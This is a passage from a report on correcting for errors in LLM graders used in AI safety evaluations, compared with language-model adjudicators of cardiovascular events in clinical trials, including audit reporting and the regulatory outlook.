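The reviewers' mistakes carry over into all of these corrections. If the true violation rate is 5%, and reviewers catch every violation but wrongly label 1% of harmless outputs as violations, the corrected rate will be about 6%, however large the audit is. Lee et al. and Kim both acknowledge treating human labels as the truth. How safe that assumption is depends on the question. In the *Dear Algo* audit, the reviewers were unanimous on only 118 of 300 cases.

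Pooling the audits of different models can make a correction widen a false gap between them. Correcting the rates for models A and B with the grader's specificity on each (98% and 94%) gives the true rate of 5% for both, but using the pooled specificity of 96% gives 2.8% for A and 7.2% for B. The gap grows from 3.8 points in the raw results to 4.4.

The problem gets worse as *J* falls. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader. The ranges are 95% intervals.

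| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Grader's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one audit for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate audits | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered, tuned, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

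In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but the correction based on one audit put it 33 points behind Qwen. The grader's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. With separate audits, the correction no longer confidently ranked Gemma behind Qwen, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was too wide to be useful. The tuned method got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead.

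In mathematics, the grader's *J* was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The interval for the difference included zero, so there was no clear evidence that the grader treated the two models differently. The correction based on one audit still showed Qwen ahead when the models were practically tied. A non-significant difference in *J* is therefore not enough to justify using one audit for both models, especially when the models are close.

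The same risk arises when a developer reuses an audit of its previous model to correct the results for a new one. Prediction-powered inference and weighting by verdict can fail just because the new model has a different violation rate. Rogan-Gladen still works if the grader's error rates have not changed, but the developer has to audit some of the new model's outputs to check. Fiedler points out that this uses up part of the saving from reusing the old audit.

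### What a report should publish

Fiedler recommends that reports say whether a result is corrected, name the method and describe the audit. He also wants them to give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals. The underlying counts are even more useful, because readers can calculate all of these figures from them and try a different correction. The running example would need the following entries, repeated for each model:

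| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Outputs graded and flagged | 10,000 graded, 640 flagged |
| Unusable grader replies | None |
| The audit's four counts | 14 violations flagged and 1 missed; 8 harmless outputs flagged and 277 passed |
| Source of the audited outputs | The same 10,000 outputs |
| Method of selection | 300 at random, each with a 3% chance of selection |
| Reviewers | Two per output, blind to the model and the verdict, with a third to settle disputes |
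| Reviewers' agreement | Their original labels, before any dispute was settled |
| Grader | Exact model version, settings and full instructions |
| Corrected rate | 4.4%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 6%, weighted by verdict |
| Uncertainty covered | Choice of audit cases and graded outputs, but not reviewer error |

If the audit sampled flagged and unflagged outputs at different rates, the report should give the counts before weighting and the number of outputs in each group. If the report compares models that answered the same prompts, it should also link each label to its prompt. Some prompts are harder than others for every model, so readers need to keep the answers to each prompt together to calculate a correct interval for the difference between models.

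## Automated adjudicators in clinical trials

Researchers have begun to test language models as adjudicators, so medicine now also has automated graders to validate. In the main studies, software relabelled events from finished trials, and researchers compared its labels with the endpoint committee's.

### How the software reaches a label

*Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* describes a system that Eli Lilly researchers built to decide whether a death was cardiovascular. In the first stage, a language model searches the patient's records for relevant events. For each event, it returns a standard name, the sentence that mentions the event, the date, and whether the sentence affirms or denies the event. The model extracted an average of 49 events per patient.

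In the second stage, GPT-4 applies the committee's guidelines to this list one question at a time. It first checks that the patient died, then considers heart attack, sudden cardiac death, heart failure, stroke and other causes in separate prompts. The heart-attack prompt, for example, covers how soon after the attack the patient died and whether diagnostic criteria or an autopsy confirmed the attack. A final prompt combines the answers into a verdict with reasons.

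The extraction stage had an F1 score of 0.82. F1 is an average of precision and sensitivity that stays low if either of them is low. Precision was 96%, but the model found only 71% of the relevant events. The second stage works from the extracted list, so it cannot recover the events the first stage missed.

The final verdicts matched the experts' on 68% of deaths. A simpler design that first summarised the records matched them on 60%. The paper doesn't report the share of deaths that the experts called cardiovascular. If it was around 70%, a program that always answered "cardiovascular" would have done just as well.

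Another language model scored the system's reasoning for 100 patients, a method the researchers acknowledge is somewhat circular. The average was 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency and 0.96 for following the guidelines, but only 0.31 for getting the timeline right. About a third of the verdicts were wrong, so reasoning can be coherent and follow the charter yet still lead to a wrong verdict. A safety grader can likewise reason well from a fact it has misread, so people who audit its explanations should check them against the transcript.

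The software described in *Natural Language Processing to Adjudicate Heart Failure Hospitalizations in Global Clinical Trials*, by Marti-Castellote, Reeder and colleagues, makes its findings easier to check. It puts each patient's symptoms, signs and treatments in a table and quotes the sentences that document them.

Newer systems also attach a confidence level to each label. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-MACE, which uses OpenAI's o1-mini to label events and a separate model, trained on adjudicated events, to estimate confidence. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) derive confidence from clinicians' earlier decisions. Their system sorts cancer patients' treatments into successive lines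 of therapy, which are not a trial endpoint, and they tested it in simulations on 136 patients.

Oni and colleagues' system sends the least-supported cases to clinicians, then gives the clinicians' decisions to the model as precedents. This may improve later labels, but a trial or safety evaluation that used the method would need to relabel the early cases at the end, as it would after any change of standard.

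### Moving to a new trial

A grader's results on the trial that supplied its training cases are weak evidence of how it will do elsewhere. *Natural Language Processing for Adjudication of Heart Failure in a Multicenter Clinical Trial* (Cunningham, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied a model built on one health system's records to INVESTED, a trial of two influenza vaccines at 157 sites in the United States and Canada. The trial's adjudication committee had attributed 1,074 of 4,060 hospitalisations to heart failure. The model agreed with the committee on 87% of all the hospitalisations, with a kappa of 0.69.

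The automated adjudicator had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 84%. At those rates, it would have counted about 1,490 heart-failure hospitalisations, almost 40% more than the committee did. A safety grader with the same error rates would badly overstate a model's violation rate, even with 87% agreement.

Fine-tuning the model on half of INVESTED's hospitalisations raised its agreement with the committee on the other half to 93%. The fine-tuning required committee labels for about 2,000 hospitalisations, and the 93% figure no longer shows how the model would perform on a trial it wasn't trained on.

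The heart-failure software had a harder test. Its developers built it with data from three international trials and tested it on a fourth, DELIVER, which compared the drug dapagliflozin with placebo in more than 6,000 patients with heart failure. The software agreed with DELIVER's committee on 83% of the possible heart-failure hospitalisations.

*Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication* (Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT-CEC, a system built on one trial, ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, and adapted to another, EUCLID, with only 20 suspected events for each endpoint. Two of the four endpoints, bleeding and cardiovascular death, were new to the system. ADAPT-CEC identified 86.4% of EUCLID's primary endpoint events, compared with 76.3% for GPT-4 used directly.

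Both systems also labelled more than 99% of non-events correctly, but that figure may overstate their accuracy on suspected events. The abstract describes 13,885 suspected events, which is also the number of patients EUCLID enrolled. If the calculation covered all patients, most of the non-events were patients with no suspected event.

Evaluators can copy the DELIVER design by developing a grader on some models and attack techniques and testing it on others. If they adapt the grader to the new models or techniques, they should report its accuracy before and after, and exclude the cases used for adaptation from the test.

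### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Pairs of reviewers on INVESTED's committee agreed with each other 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The fine-tuned model's figure was 93%, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the model approximated human reproducibility. However, members of one committee share a charter and often unwritten conventions, and a model trained on their labels can learn those conventions too.

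Two separate committees provide a tougher comparison, and in TECOS they agreed on 83% of possible heart-failure hospitalisations, the same rate as the software and the committee in DELIVER. Both studies covered events that were already suspected, whereas INVESTED included every hospitalisation, many of which were presumably easy to rule out. The DELIVER software may therefore disagree with a committee about as often as another committee would, but the trials differ too much for a precise comparison.

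The same rate of disagreement can have very different effects on the event count. In TECOS, most of the second committee's changes cancelled out. Before fine-tuning, the INVESTED model would have added about 480 hospitalisations and dropped about 60. A safety audit should therefore report the cases a grader adds separately from the cases it drops, even when the grader agrees with people as often as people agree with one another.

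### Referring uncertain cases to people

Participants at DCRI's 2021 workshop thought software was suitable for extracting data but might not be ready to identify events directly. They suggested having software decide the clear cases and people decide the rest.

In DELIVER, the software was uncertain about 16% of events. Marti-Castellote and colleagues calculate that sending only those events to human reviewers would have cut the committee's workload by 84% and raised agreement from 83% to 91%. The calculation assumes that the reviewers would always reproduce the committee's original label. On that assumption, the software must have agreed with the committee on about 89% of the confident cases, since 0.84 × 0.89 + 0.16 ≈ 0.91. It agreed on only about half of the uncertain ones, so its confidence identified the difficult cases.

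A new group of reviewers would probably not reproduce every label, particularly on cases this hard. If they matched the original committee on 80% of these hard cases, overall agreement would be about 88%.

In the conference talk *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*, Badrouchi (2025) reports higher agreement, 96%, when the DELIVER software was confident. If that applied to the same 84% of events, human review of the rest would have brought overall agreement to about 97%, not 91%. Badrouchi may have defined confidence more narrowly. There may also be a mix-up between two results in the talk's online summary, which gives 96% as the accuracy of a separate data-extraction task as well.

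Marti-Castellote and colleagues tested Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI, a trial of two drug treatments in 5,661 patients who had had a heart attack. The table combines their results with DELIVER's. The last two columns, and the 89% for heart failure, are calculations from the published figures:

| Possible event | Software confident | Agreement when confident | Agreement when uncertain | Share of all disagreements in confident cases |
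|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-failure hospitalisation (DELIVER) | 84% | 89% | about 50% | about 53% |
| Cardiovascular death (PARADISE-MI) | 69% | 97% | about 61% | about 15% |
| Heart attack (PARADISE-MI) | 46% | 89% | about 65% | about 21% |
| Stroke (PARADISE-MI) | 81% | 88% | about 66% | about 61% |

Referral works well for deaths, where people would read 31% of the files and see about 85% of the disagreements. It works much worse for strokes and heart failure, because more than half of the disagreements are in files that nobody would read. Heart attacks are in between, but people would have to read more than half of the files. Badrouchi reports that the software had trouble extracting laboratory results such as troponin, which may be one reason it was so often unsure about heart attacks.

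In EUCLID, Vemulapalli and colleagues had people review the 30% of suspected events for which ADAPT-CEC's predictions were least certain. This raised the share of endpoints identified from 86.4% to 95.6%, recovering about two-thirds of the missed events. The F1 score of this combined approach for heart attacks was still only 0.80. Because the human labels were also the reference, all the remaining errors were in cases classified only by the software.

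The researchers could count these confident errors because a committee had already adjudicated every event. In a new trial that sent people only the uncertain cases, nobody would see them, just as nobody reviews the errors that a panel of graders makes unanimously. Also sending people a random sample of the confident cases would let the trial estimate the error rate. If 11% of those labels were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain about 22 errors, enough to estimate that the rate is between roughly 7% and 16%.

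People can also choose which cases to review by the software's label instead of its confidence. Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, had software screen the records of a 2,512-patient trial for conversations about what patients wanted from their care, and people then checked the passages it selected. This found 92.6% of the conversations, saved many hours of reading and reduced the trial's statistical power only a little. As in any two-stage review, people could not recover conversations the software had missed.

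### Recomputing the treatment effect

Three of these studies also recalculated the trial's result with the software's labels:

| Trial | Labels | Hazard ratio | Hazard ratio with committee's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DELIVER | Heart-failure software | 0.76 (0.66 to 0.88) | 0.77 (0.67 to 0.89) |
| PARADISE-MI | Auto-MACE | 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07) | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.05) |
| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC with human review | 1.04 (0.94 to 1.15) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
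| EUCLID | ADAPT-CEC alone | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| EUCLID | GPT-4 | 1.06 (0.95 to 1.19) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |

A matching hazard ratio supports the trial's conclusion but is a weak test of the software. GPT-4 missed nearly a quarter of EUCLID's endpoints and still produced a similar hazard ratio. EUCLID had found almost no difference between its two treatments, and a grader that misses events equally often in both arms will usually find no difference either.

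Even in a trial with a real effect, a useless grader can reproduce the committee's estimate of that effect. Suppose sites refer 400 possible events on placebo and 300 on a drug, in arms of equal size. The committee confirms three-quarters of each, leaving 300 and 225, a ratio of 0.75. A program that tossed a coin for every file would confirm about 200 and 150, giving the same ratio, but would contradict the committee on about half of the files. The ratios match because the referrals already differed by that ratio. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found a similar pattern in real data, where the sites' unreviewed reports usually gave much the same treatment effect as the committee's labels.

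The test is more demanding in an AI evaluation where the grader labels every output. Replacing the grader with a coin toss would give both models a violation rate of 50% and erase any difference between them. But if a crude filter first selects the suspicious outputs, the filter can produce most of the difference between the models, as the sites' referrals do in a trial.

Comparing the grader's error rates between the arms is more direct. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, using 1,046 interviews from a Chinese trial of two ways of assessing suspected heart disease. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2-7B, to extract five facts from each transcript, including whether the patient had died, gone to hospital or taken medication. The reference labels came from three follow-up staff who judged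 the calls alone, so the system prepares cases for adjudication rather than replacing the committee. Shi and colleagues cross-validated the model on interviews held out from its training but drawn from the same trial.

Overall agreement with the staff was 93.4% in one arm and 93.9% in the other. Sensitivity was 96.9% and 98.1%, and specificity was about 95% in both. None of these differences was statistically significant. The odds of agreement on the medication question, however, differed between the arms by a factor of 2.8 after adjustment for other characteristics (p = 0.004). This difference could be due to chance, because the model got only about 37 medication labels wrong and the researchers tested many possible associations. It is still a reason for an audit to compare error rates label by label.

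The model sometimes counted an operation from before the trial as a new one, and speech-recognition software once transcribed a word as something that sounded like "dead", which led to a false report of death. Such errors could be more common in one arm if it had more earlier operations or poorer recordings. Randomisation makes that imbalance unlikely in a trial, but comparisons between AI models lack this protection.

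### What regulators have said

Neither the FDA nor the European Medicines Agency (EMA) appears to have published specific requirements for automated event adjudication. EMA's report on AI for 2024 lists event adjudication among the uses that European regulators had discussed, and an EMA annex records that developers were exploring generative AI for it. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a law firm's summary of the following year's discussions, mentions endpoint assessment. These documents show that companies are raising the subject, but not that regulators have approved automated adjudication.

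In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for decisions about drugs, and its web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance as a draft in mid-2026. Before the draft appeared, an FDA official told Citeline, in *US FDA Guidance On Artificial Intelligence For Regulatory Decision-Making Expected This Year*, that the agency would judge whether a model was credible enough for a particular "context of use". On that principle, software that gathers facts for a committee would presumably need less supporting evidence than software whose labels go straight into the trial's count.

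FDA officials have been more specific about endpoints that come from wearable sensors and other digital devices. According to RAPS's *FDA officials review best practices for validating digitally derived endpoints*, they want sponsors to validate such an endpoint in the intended patients and to plan in advance for missing data. They also warned that clearing a device does not validate the endpoint it measures. In ACC's *AI and The Changing Landscape of Clinical Trials* (2026), Stanford cardiologist Sneha Jain similarly describes a "chasm" between FDA clearance and proven benefit, but she expects automated adjudication to be standard practice by 2030.

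The nearest precedent may be AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that AIM-NASH has gone through regulatory qualification but that pathologists remain responsible for the final reading. This is stricter than referral by confidence, in which no person reads the cases graded with high confidence.

The FDA may issue more guidance on AI, which RAPS reports is on its drug centre's 2026 guidance agenda. An FDA official said at a meeting covered by RAPS that companies had asked for practical examples. A useful example for adjudication would specify how many of the model's high-confidence decisions people must check and what a sponsor should do if the model changes before the trial ends.
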